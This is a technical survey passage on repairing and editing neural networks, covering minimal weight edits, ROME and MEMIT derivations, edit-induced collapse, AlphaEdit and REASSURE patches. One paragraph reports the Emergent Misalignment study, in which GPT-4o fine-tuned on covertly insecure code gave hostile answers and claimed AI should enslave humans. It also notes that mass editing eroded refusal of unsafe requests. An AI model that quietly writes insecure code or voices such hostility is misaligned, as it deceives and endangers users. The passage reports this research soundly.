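Fu and Li tested what Goldberger's minimal output-layer edits do to a classifier of handwritten digits. The network had a *watermark*, a set of images with deliberately chosen labels that can help prove who owns the network. The edits had to change the network's answers for some of these images to any other label. Fu and Li couldn't run Goldberger's code, so they measured the edited networks that Goldberger and colleagues had published.

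| Watermark images removed | Accuracy on ordinary digits (%) | Average change in output on ordinary digits (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 87.5 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 57.1 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 6.7 | 0.90 |

Every edit removed its watermark images, but after 25 the network did worse than random guessing, which would get about 10 percent right.

A measure of weight change leaves out how many inputs use each weight, and how strongly. Suppose an output unit receives two features. The first equals 2 for every input, while the second equals 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Each of these edits raises the output at the target by 1:

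| Change to the two weights | Sum of absolute changes | Change at the target | Change at every other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first edit has the lowest sum of absolute changes, and the second has the lowest sum of squared changes. Both change the first weight most because its feature is larger, so a small change to that weight has a large effect on the output. The effect is just as large at every other input. The edit without side effects is the largest of the three, so a program that minimises weight change will never return it.

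A digit classifier has no feature as perfectly selective as the second one here, but the same preference applies. In the watermarked network, the output layer combines 150 features that all digits share. The solver used the features of the watermark images to search for the smallest weight change, but the problem it solved included no information about which features ordinary digits rely on.

Decoupled repair minimises weight change too, and Fu and Li found that it also loses accuracy as the number of repaired images grows. They compared it with fine-tuning on a digit classifier and on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights:

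| Network and method | Accuracy before (%) | 10 images repaired | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, decoupled repair | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Digits, fine-tuning | 98.0 | 97.6 | 78.6 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet, decoupled repair | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, fine-tuning | 83.1 | 77.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 |

Minimising the change helped, since decoupled repair beat fine-tuning in every column of the table, but most of that advantage disappeared with 50 images on AlexNet. On a simplified collision-avoidance network, repairing 20 faulty linear regions lowered accuracy from about 98 to 83.1 percent, and 8 percent of the previously correct regions that were tested became wrong.

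### Repairs that keep the ordinary network

A decoupled network needs extra weights and special software to run. Copying the repaired weights back into an ordinary network doesn't work in general. In the one-input example, the second unit would become ReLU(2.13x − 1), which switches on at x = 0.47. It would be active at the first target, x = 0.5, and raise the output there to −0.73, outside the required range.

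*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas et al., 2023) solves this by adding conditions to the linear program. At each repaired input, every affected unit must stay on a chosen side of its threshold, normally the side it was on before the edit. The output at those inputs is then linear in the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Boundaries can still move, as long as they don't cross a repaired input.

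In the one-input example, the second unit must stay off at x = 0.5. If only the same two weights and bias may change, the smallest repair is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1. The second unit becomes ReLU(2.2x − 1.1), which switches on at x = 0.5. The total weight change is slightly larger than in the decoupled repair, 1.9 instead of 1.73, but the output no longer jumps. The repair still has a global effect, raising the output at x = 2 by 1.1.

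Tao and colleagues compared the two methods on three digit classifiers, repairing 100 foggy digits in each:

| Network | Drawdown, ordinary network | Drawdown, decoupled | Gain on other foggy digits, ordinary network | Gain, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | 1.3 | 2.1 | 31.5 | 23.3 |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | 2.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | 1.4 | 3.9 | 24.7 | 6.6 |

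(All figures are in percentage points.)

Their method did less damage and generalised better on all three. It also worked on two much larger image classifiers, ResNet-152 and VGG19, where decoupled repair ran out of memory. Correcting the classification of 50 photographs that such networks commonly get wrong took about an hour or less and lowered their accuracy by 1.3 and 0.7 points.

The method can also repair whole regions of inputs. Correcting the corners of a region isn't enough if the region contains a boundary. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the output had to stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3, but repairing the two endpoints left the output at 0.53 at x = 2. So they first adjust the weights to make the network linear across the whole region, then correct the corners. This approach took 102 seconds to make ACAS Xu satisfy five safety rules for every valid input.

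Any network the method returns is guaranteed to meet the editor's specification, but the guarantee does not cover other inputs. The method may also fail to find a repair that exists. Tao and colleagues describe minimising the change as a proxy for low drawdown. They minimise the change in both the weights and the output, but they measure the output change only at the inputs being repaired.

Rounding the weights afterwards can break even that guarantee, because the smallest repair usually only just satisfies the conditions. In the decoupled example, rounding Δ₃ from 1.133… to 1.13 gives an output of −0.205 at x = 1.5, just below the permitted minimum of −0.2. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves different upper bounds on the difficulty of repair for weights restricted to a finite grid and for weights that can take any value. It therefore treats rounding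 after a continuous search as a change to the problem.

### Listing the answers that must not change

If a small weight change doesn't preserve other outputs, an editor can explicitly require the edit to preserve them. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for transformers, where exact repair had mostly been limited to the final layer. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, includes a solver-based repair of that layer. Other researchers give up the guarantee to handle larger networks. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the units that contribute most to a fault and searches for better weights for them.

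Hsu and colleagues edit the layer just before the final one in BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Their method takes a list of inputs to correct and a list of inputs whose answers must stay the same. For each input, the required answer must outscore every other answer by a set margin. The method restricts the edit to a few directions and finds the smallest such edit, by squared size, that meets these conditions according to the first-order rule. Because this rule is only approximate in an ordinary network, the method then recomputes the gradients and repeats the search until every listed correction works, which took four to six rounds.

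They tested it on about 105 sentences that someone had altered slightly to make the models misjudge whether they were positive or negative. They varied the number of protected reviews and then measured accuracy on 2,000 other reviews, all of which the models had judged correctly just before the repair:

| Protected reviews | Other reviews still correct, DistilBERT (%) | Other reviews still correct, BERT (%) | New altered sentences correct, DistilBERT (%) | New altered sentences correct, BERT (%) |
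|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| 50 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| 200 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| 800 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 69.0 | 64.7 |
| 2,400 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 64.3 | 60.8 |

With no protected reviews, the smallest edit reversed nearly every answer, whereas guessing would have got half of them right. The models had probably misjudged the altered sentences because those sentences had features typical of the opposite class. Swapping "positive" and "negative" would correct them, and may require a smaller weight change than learning to tell them apart from ordinary reviews.

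Protecting 800 reviews preserved all 800 answers, but the answers to 7 to 9 percent of the other reviews still changed. The protected reviews serve as a sample of the behaviour the model should keep. A larger sample limits the damage more, but it also limits how well the correction spreads, as the falling scores on new altered sentences show.

Fine-tuning all the layers on the same two lists also corrected every altered sentence. It kept 93.6 percent of the other reviews correct for DistilBERT and 93.8 percent for BERT, slightly more than the repair with 800 protected reviews. But it did worse on new altered sentences, getting 50.2 and 56.7 percent right. On a smaller task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning preserved more of the other answers in one model and the repair preserved more in the other.

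Hsu and colleagues' method also calculates a distance for each corrected answer. If the features entering the edited layer move less than this distance, the answer is guaranteed not to change. The distance is the answer's lead divided by twice the layers' Lipschitz constant, the most that they can amplify a change. Because it applies to features, it doesn't directly show which rewordings of a sentence are safe. It is also very conservative. When the researchers perturbed the features at random, half of the answers held until the perturbation was roughly 25 times that distance in DistilBERT, and 250 to 400 times in BERT.

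## Editing single facts in language models

Listing the answers to protect, as Hsu and colleagues did, works if the editor knows which answers matter. But a language model can answer questions about millions of subjects, and no list covers them all. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method behind the Twitter edit that broke GPT-J, instead uses a statistical summary of ordinary text to find the edit to one layer that installs the new fact while changing the layer's output across that text as little as possible.

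### A feed-forward layer as keys and values

Meng and colleagues treat a feed-forward block as a memory. At each position in the text, the block's first weight matrix and nonlinearity produce a list of features called a *key*, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a *value*, v = Wk, which the block adds to the model's running state at that position. Editing W changes the values that the keys retrieve.

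In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the important key is at the last token of the subject's name. On their account, the value retrieved there carries facts about the Space Needle, including its city, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

Other researchers use "key" and "value" differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a view in which each hidden unit has one fixed key (its incoming weights) and one fixed value (its outgoing weights). For Meng and colleagues, the key is the whole list of features. There are then infinitely many possible keys, and the same matrix, W, maps them all to their values, so any change to W changes the value of every key that overlaps with that change.

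### Deriving the rank-one edit

Let the columns of K be keys collected from ordinary text and the columns of V their values. The edited matrix Ŵ should give the key k\* a new value v\* and otherwise match K to V as closely as possible:

> minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Meng and colleagues assume that the original W is already the best least-squares match, which means that

> WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

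The condition Ŵk\* = v\* adds one term to this equation, containing an unknown column vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

> ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

> Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The edit is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a *rank-one edit*. Putting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives the remaining unknown:

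> Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the *covariance* of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean. It measures how strongly ordinary text activates each feature and each pair of features together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia and reuse it for every edit to that layer.

They compute k\* by placing short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the keys at the name's last token, which should help the edit work in different contexts. They use gradient descent to find a v\* that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.

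### The change at other keys

Multiplying the edit by any other key k shows how much the value there changes:

> change at k = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change at the target, so the fraction is the relative change. Without C⁻¹, the formula would be the one for the smallest edit to an output layer. C⁻¹ steers the edit away from features used heavily in ordinary text and towards those seldom used.

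Suppose that ordinary text produces ten keys with two features each. Nine of the keys are (2, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has 36 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the target key is (2, 1), the relative changes are:

| Key | Number in the sample | Smallest weight change | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

ROME lowers the sum of squared changes over the ten ordinary keys from 5.8 to 0.9 by moving most of the disturbance to the one key that shares the target's rare feature. In a language model, the keys most likely to share such a feature are those of closely related subjects, which make up little of a general text sample. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the average harm to neighbouring subjects was small, with the CounterFact score for them falling from 78.1 to 75.4 percent.

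Volunteers who compared text from edited models also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from constrained fine-tuning, though they more often rated it as consistent with the new fact.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the method to many facts at once. Its editor, MEMIT, takes a matrix K₁ of target keys and a matrix R of required changes, and computes

> Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

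With MEMIT, the new facts no longer have to hold exactly, because its formula balances errors on them against changes in how the model handles ordinary text. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MEMIT sets this balance by multiplying the average covariance of randomly sampled keys by 15,000. MEMIT also spreads the change roughly equally over several layers. It edits the earliest layer first and recomputes the remaining edits as it goes, because each edit alters the input to later layers.

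### Causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise obscures the subject's name, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal state from the normal run, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such results predict where an edit will work. They used ROME to edit 652 facts that GPT-J knew, at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance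 in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects.

The 94.7 percent figure is probably due largely to the last layer, the only one where average success fell below 96 percent. But the tracing result doesn't depend on that layer, since the correlation within most layers was close to zero. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

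Benz and colleagues observed something similar when they edited GPT-2 XL to output Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, a word related to South Africa first appeared among the top ten candidates at layer 39. After an edit to layer 17, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. In this one case, the edit seems to have added a strong new signal early on rather than replacing the fact where the model normally retrieves it.

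### How one edit can break a model

Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit one CounterFact fact at a time, restoring the original model before each edit. Some of these single edits caused GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b to collapse. The formula derived above gives no reason to expect this, because C⁻¹ makes the denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* positive for every nonzero key, and the edit minimises the change on ordinary text.

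Two papers independently traced the failures to ROME's published code, which computed something slightly different. They are *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024). Write k̄ for the averaged key, which comes from texts with random words before the subject, and kᵘ for the key from the prompt alone. The derivation uses k̄ throughout, but the code mixed the two:

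> Δ = (v\* − Wkᵘ) · k̄ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ)

Multiplying Δ by kᵘ gives exactly v\* − Wkᵘ, so the layer still produces the desired value for the edited prompt. At any other key k, however, the relative change is now

> k̄ᵀC⁻¹k / k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ

If the two versions of the key are similar, the mix-up makes little difference. If they barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero, so the edit has to be very large to produce the required change at the target. The output for any key that overlaps normally with k̄ then changes far more than the output at the target.

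In the two-feature example, let k̄ be (2, 1), as before, but suppose that the prompt alone produces the key (0.9, 0). The denominator falls from 1.11 to 0.05. The relative change rises from 0.1 to 2.2 at the nine common keys, and from 0.9 to 20 at the rare key.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* measured the denominator for edits that broke a model and for 1,000 others. It then repeated the edits with k̄ in every position:

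| Model | Average denominator, normal edits | Average denominator, collapse cases | Original perplexity | Highest perplexity in collapse cases, ROME's code | Highest perplexity in collapse cases, matched keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The average size of the numerator differed much less. In GPT-2-XL, the numerator was about twice as large in the collapse cases, while the denominator was 240 times smaller. Matching the keys removed the collapse in all three models, which is strong evidence for this cause.

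### Why only some facts cause collapse

In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt, as in "Twitter was acquired by". ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, which in these prompts is also the first token of the text. In these models, the first token receives no information from other tokens, and its features differ sharply from those at later positions, whatever the word. The averaged key lacks these unusual features because most of the texts used to compute it put other words before the subject.

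The researchers confirmed the role of position in two ways. In ordinary prompts that had caused no trouble, the first token had the same unusual features. When they put random text before the collapse prompts, the subject's features became normal.

Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid the problem because their software adds a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. Removing the marker made these models collapse as well. Llama2-7b also has the marker, but 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact edits still made it collapse, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Nobody has explained why the full stop matters, although matching the keys prevents these collapses too.

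Benz and colleagues tested the pattern on three new edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | New answer | Subject | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is located on the continent of | Antarctica | one token, at the start | perplexity rose 50-fold |
| The capital of Germany is | Paris | one token, mid-prompt | no harm |
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of | Australia | several tokens, at the start | no harm |

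In the two harmless edits, the denominator and the size of the weight change were both around 10. In the China edit, both differed from that by three orders of magnitude. China and Germany are both single tokens, so the important difference between their prompts is the subject's position. Sri Lanka opens its prompt, but its last token is not the first token of the text. Three cases are few, but all three fit the pattern, and none was among the facts used to find it.

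### What the fix does and does not repair

Using one version of the key everywhere fixes the problem. Gupta and colleagues call the version with averaged keys r-ROME, and Benz and colleagues found that it brought all the measurements for the China edit back to normal. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, r-ROME also scored higher than the original code on paraphrases (99.1 against 96.3 percent) and on neighbouring subjects (80.6 against 75.8 percent).

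However, edits with matched keys mostly fail for the facts that used to cause collapse. The corrected edit attaches the new value to k̄, but a prompt that opens with the subject still produces kᵘ, which barely overlaps with k̄. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports success rates of 5 percent in GPT-2-XL, 31 percent in GPT-J and 19 percent in Llama2-7b for these edits.

Putting random text before the prompt when using the edited model raised success to between 91 and 100 percent, but generalisation to paraphrases stayed between 17 and 33 percent. The original code had produced the new value despite a tiny overlap by making a change that damaged the model's behaviour on every other input. The corrected code avoids that damage, but users must know to put a few words before the question.

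### Damage that builds up over many edits

r-ROME also prevents sudden collapse when one model receives many edits in a row. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured 97.9 percent success, compared with 62.4 percent for the original code. But the score on neighbouring subjects was only 59.5 percent, about 21 points lower than when each edit started from a fresh model. The total weight change also kept growing, and they note that general abilities still decline at scale.

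*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this gradual damage in Llama-3-8B, using MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability stayed stable in the early rounds, deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

To find out what had changed, they split each weight matrix into simple parts by *singular value decomposition*:

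> W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component in the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the *singular value* σᵢ and outputs the result in the direction uᵢ. (These vᵢ are directions, not the values that ROME writes.) The parts with the largest singular values are the *dominant* ones. Keeping only the top parts, whose singular values added up to 5 percent of the total, preserved about 63 percent of the original performance on general language tests.

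Zhang and colleagues then added random changes of the same total size to different groups of directions. Changes to the dominant directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest ones had little effect. This is another reason the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effects.

During the 2,000 edits, the dominant directions gradually rotated, and by round 20 they were almost at right angles to their original positions. The timing alone does not prove that this rotation caused the collapse, because performance began to fall quickly after round 10, while the overall similarity of the dominant parts to the original ones dropped sharply only after about round 15.

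A better test is to protect those directions and see whether the model still works. The researchers' method, REVIVE, removes from each edit any component that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, adding REVIVE to MEMIT raised edit success from 62.3 to 95.6 percent and the score on neighbouring subjects from 48.1 to 62.2 percent. Across the editors they tested, models with this protection kept an average of 86 percent of their performance on general tests.

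REVIVE also limits how large the weights become. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the size of the weight matrix from 105.5 to 20,947, but only to 163.5 with REVIVE. REVIVE's success therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from protecting particular directions and how much from preventing runaway growth. The experiment with equal-sized random changes separates the two and shows that direction matters.

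### Confining edits to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaEdit, which also restricts the direction of an edit but uses ordinary text to determine the permitted directions. It is designed to prevent changes along heavily used directions, which ROME and MEMIT only penalise.

Let K₀ contain the keys of facts that the model should keep. If an edit Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and none of those keys retrieves a different value. The directions that meet this condition form the *null space* of K₀. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They then compute a matrix P that removes from any edit the part lying outside the null space. For a single new fact, the relative change at another key k works out as

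> k\*ᵀPk / k\*ᵀPk\*

P replaces C⁻¹ in ROME's formula. In the two-feature example, suppose the sample contains only keys of the form (2, 0). The null space is then the second feature, and the edit has no effect on those keys. But it changes the value at (0, 1) by the same amount as at the target, because the sample contained no such key. If the sample had included even one, the edit would have had no unused direction left.

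Real samples rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. This makes the protection approximate even for the sampled facts. Another term in the method discourages changes to facts that earlier edits installed.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the main experiment, which made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

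| Model | Editor | Success (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| | AlphaEdit, repeated | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| | AlphaEdit, repeated | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 |

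AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT in every comparison, and the new results closely match the old ones. Yet the score on neighbouring subjects fell by more than 20 points in Llama-3-8B, despite the proof that preserved knowledge does not change. The proof covers the keys in the sample, but a neighbour's key may use directions that the sample does not.

AlphaEdit's protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan found that performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. They point out that the null space has a limited number of dimensions and that AlphaEdit computes it only once. Its advantage was uneven in newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them less able to refuse unsafe requests.

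The number of edits a model can take before it degrades depends on how many are made at once. Zhang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit, applied in batches of 100, destroyed Llama-3-8B's general abilities after 8,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* applied one edit at a time to the instruction-tuned version of the model and found a sharp decline after 2,000. Smaller batches require many more separate weight changes for the same number of facts, though the difference between the models may also matter.

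### Solving all the edits together

An editor such as MEMIT can install 10,000 facts at once without destroying the model, but making the same number of edits one by one can ruin it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* attributes this difference to how far the weights can move. A network with a single weight is enough to illustrate the argument.

Suppose that ordinary text contributes 1 to C and that every edit has a key of 1. In the worst case, every edit pushes the weight the same way, and each asks for an output 1 higher than the current one. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, every time. An editor that also protects earlier edits includes their keys in the denominator, so its steps shrink to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Solving all the edits jointly measures each required change from the original output instead, which gives a total of t/(t + 1) after t edits:

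| Number of edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier edits | Solving jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

The paper proves corresponding upper limits for full weight matrices. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits in the first case, logarithmically in the second, and stays constant in the third. The proof assumes that the keys and the required changes stay within fixed bounds. But as a model approaches collapse, both can grow with its weights, so actual growth can be explosive.

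The paper also shows how to get the joint solution when edits arrive one at a time. The editor keeps a copy of the original weights and a running sum of the key products kkᵀ. At each step, it adds only the part of the required change at the new key that earlier edits have not made. The result is the same as solving all the edits together from the beginning. This equivalence is exact only if the edit changes one layer or if each layer has independent targets. Even then, rounding errors can accumulate.

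Using MEMIT's objective in this way, the researchers made 10,000 successive CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B:

| Measure (%) | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the target | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrases | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Judging sentiment (SST) | 83.0 | 81.5 |

The model kept nearly all its general ability, and the size of its most affected weight matrix grew only from 170 to 212 between the two measurements. But locality was already very low after 1,000 edits. This locality score is not comparable with AlphaEdit's, because this test requires the output to stay the same. Even so, a model can avoid collapse and still give different answers to most of the questions that the edits should not have affected.

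### Broad changes that are not damage

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour widely without destroying its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. It could still write coherently, unlike GPT-J after the Twitter edit. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, which suggests that the model had generalised from the apparent intent behind the examples. The training used thousands of examples with a common pattern, so the result is not evidence that correcting the output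 at one input would have a similar effect.

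## Adding a component that is active only near the target

Almost every edit described so far changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs. Another approach leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a component that outputs zero except near the target. The main difficulty is deciding which inputs count as near.

### Patching one linear region

Fu and Li designed REASSURE, a repair method for ReLU networks that adds the output of a small *patch network* to the original network's output. They demonstrate it on the network y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output must lie between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6.

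REASSURE first finds the linear region that contains the faulty input. In this example, that region is the part of the square where both units are active (x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂), and the network's output there is y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. In a deeper network, every hidden unit contributes one such inequality.

The method then fits a correction p, a linear function plus a constant, that brings the output within the limits everywhere in the region. If several corrections would work, a linear program finds the one whose largest absolute value in the region is smallest. For this network, Fu and Li give p = −½x₁ − ½x₂. This lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 1.7, and the region's highest output, at (1, 1), from 3 to 2.

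This correction is slightly wrong at the corner (0.2, 0.4), where the original output is 0 and the corrected output is −0.3, below the permitted minimum. Subtracting a third of the original output instead would keep the output within both limits. The largest correction would still be 1, and the output at (0.9, 0.9) would be 1.73.

Applied everywhere, p would be one more global change. REASSURE therefore builds a *support network*, g, which equals 1 in the region and falls to 0 just outside it. Let s be the amount by which an input satisfies one of the region's conditions, with a negative s meaning that the condition fails. Two ReLU units compute

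> ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

This equals 1 if s is zero or more, equals 0 if s is −1/γ or less, and has slope γ in between. Another ReLU unit adds the results for all m conditions and subtracts m − 1. Its output, g, is 1 if every condition holds and 0 if any condition fails by 1/γ or more.

The complete patch is

> h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where K is at least as large as the absolute value of p at any permitted input. If g is 1, h equals p. If g is 0, neither ReLU is active and h is 0. In between, the patch shrinks the correction by K(1 − g), stopping at zero. The effect is similar to multiplying p by g, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly.

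With Fu and Li's correction, γ = 10 and K = 1, the outputs are:

| Input | Position | g | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | target | 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | same region | 1 | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| (0.45, 0.9) | on the boundary | 1 | 1.25 | 0.575 |
| (0.43, 0.9) | just outside | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.965 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | further outside | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | far outside | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

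The patch changes outputs only in the region that contains the faulty input. The input (0.9, 0.2) is in the same region, so its output changes too, even though it was already within the limits.

If two faulty regions touch, adding both patches would correct their shared border twice. REASSURE instead applies the first region's correction to both regions, then adds the difference between the two corrections in the second region only.

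### The guarantees and their conditions

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE always finds a patch that makes the network meet the specification. Linear regions that don't touch a patched region keep exactly the same outputs. The outputs of a region that does touch one may change near the border, but if they were all correct before, they remain correct. The largest change anywhere is no greater than in any other valid repair that is linear on the faulty region. REASSURE runs in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

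These guarantees require a continuous, piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, and a bounded range of inputs. The permitted outputs must form a convex set, so that any value between two permitted outputs is also permitted. γ must also be large enough. The proofs show that a suitable value exists but don't give one, and Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound to future work.

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) compares REASSURE with a competing method on controllers for assistive devices. REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the repaired regions but made the controller perform much worse there, which shows that a repair can meet its specification without preserving good behaviour. It also introduced 500 times as many new faulty samples as the competing method. These results don't necessarily contradict the proofs, which protect a neighbouring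 region only if it was entirely correct before the repair and γ is large enough.

### Small regions and large patches

Fu and Li took a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.0 percent accurate and repaired its output on 100 images it had misclassified. They measured the average change in output over all training and test images, and separately at random points near the 100 images. The largest possible change is 1.

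| Method | Average change, all images | Average change near repaired images | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 0.0011 | 0.25 | 99.0 |
| Retraining on the original data | 0.0084 | 0.85 | 99.0 |
| Decoupled repair | 0.0916 | 0.51 | 96.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2383 | 0.80 | 81.9 |

REASSURE's average change of 0.0011 includes the 100 repaired images, which could account for all of it, so the other images changed very little. REASSURE also removed the earlier experiment's watermark images with no loss of accuracy.

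But the repairs hardly generalised. The test set has 10,000 images, so correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by one percentage point, and the table shows no gain beyond that. The same is true of the repairs of 10, 20 and 50 images. In a space of 784 pixel values, the linear region around an image seems to contain almost no other real images. Many digits that a person would call similar to the repaired one lie in other regions.

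Linear regions are more useful when a network has few inputs. A simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs gave wrong advice in 87 regions. REASSURE repaired all of them in 2.5 seconds without breaking any of the 79 correct regions tested. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 percent, whereas decoupled repair lowered it to 85.6 percent.

Each patch in that network added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters to a network that had roughly 3,000. Decoupled repair doubles the number of parameters, regardless of how many regions it repairs. A patch's size grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of conditions that define the region. AlexNet has 60 million parameters, and a patch on its input image would need about 500 million.

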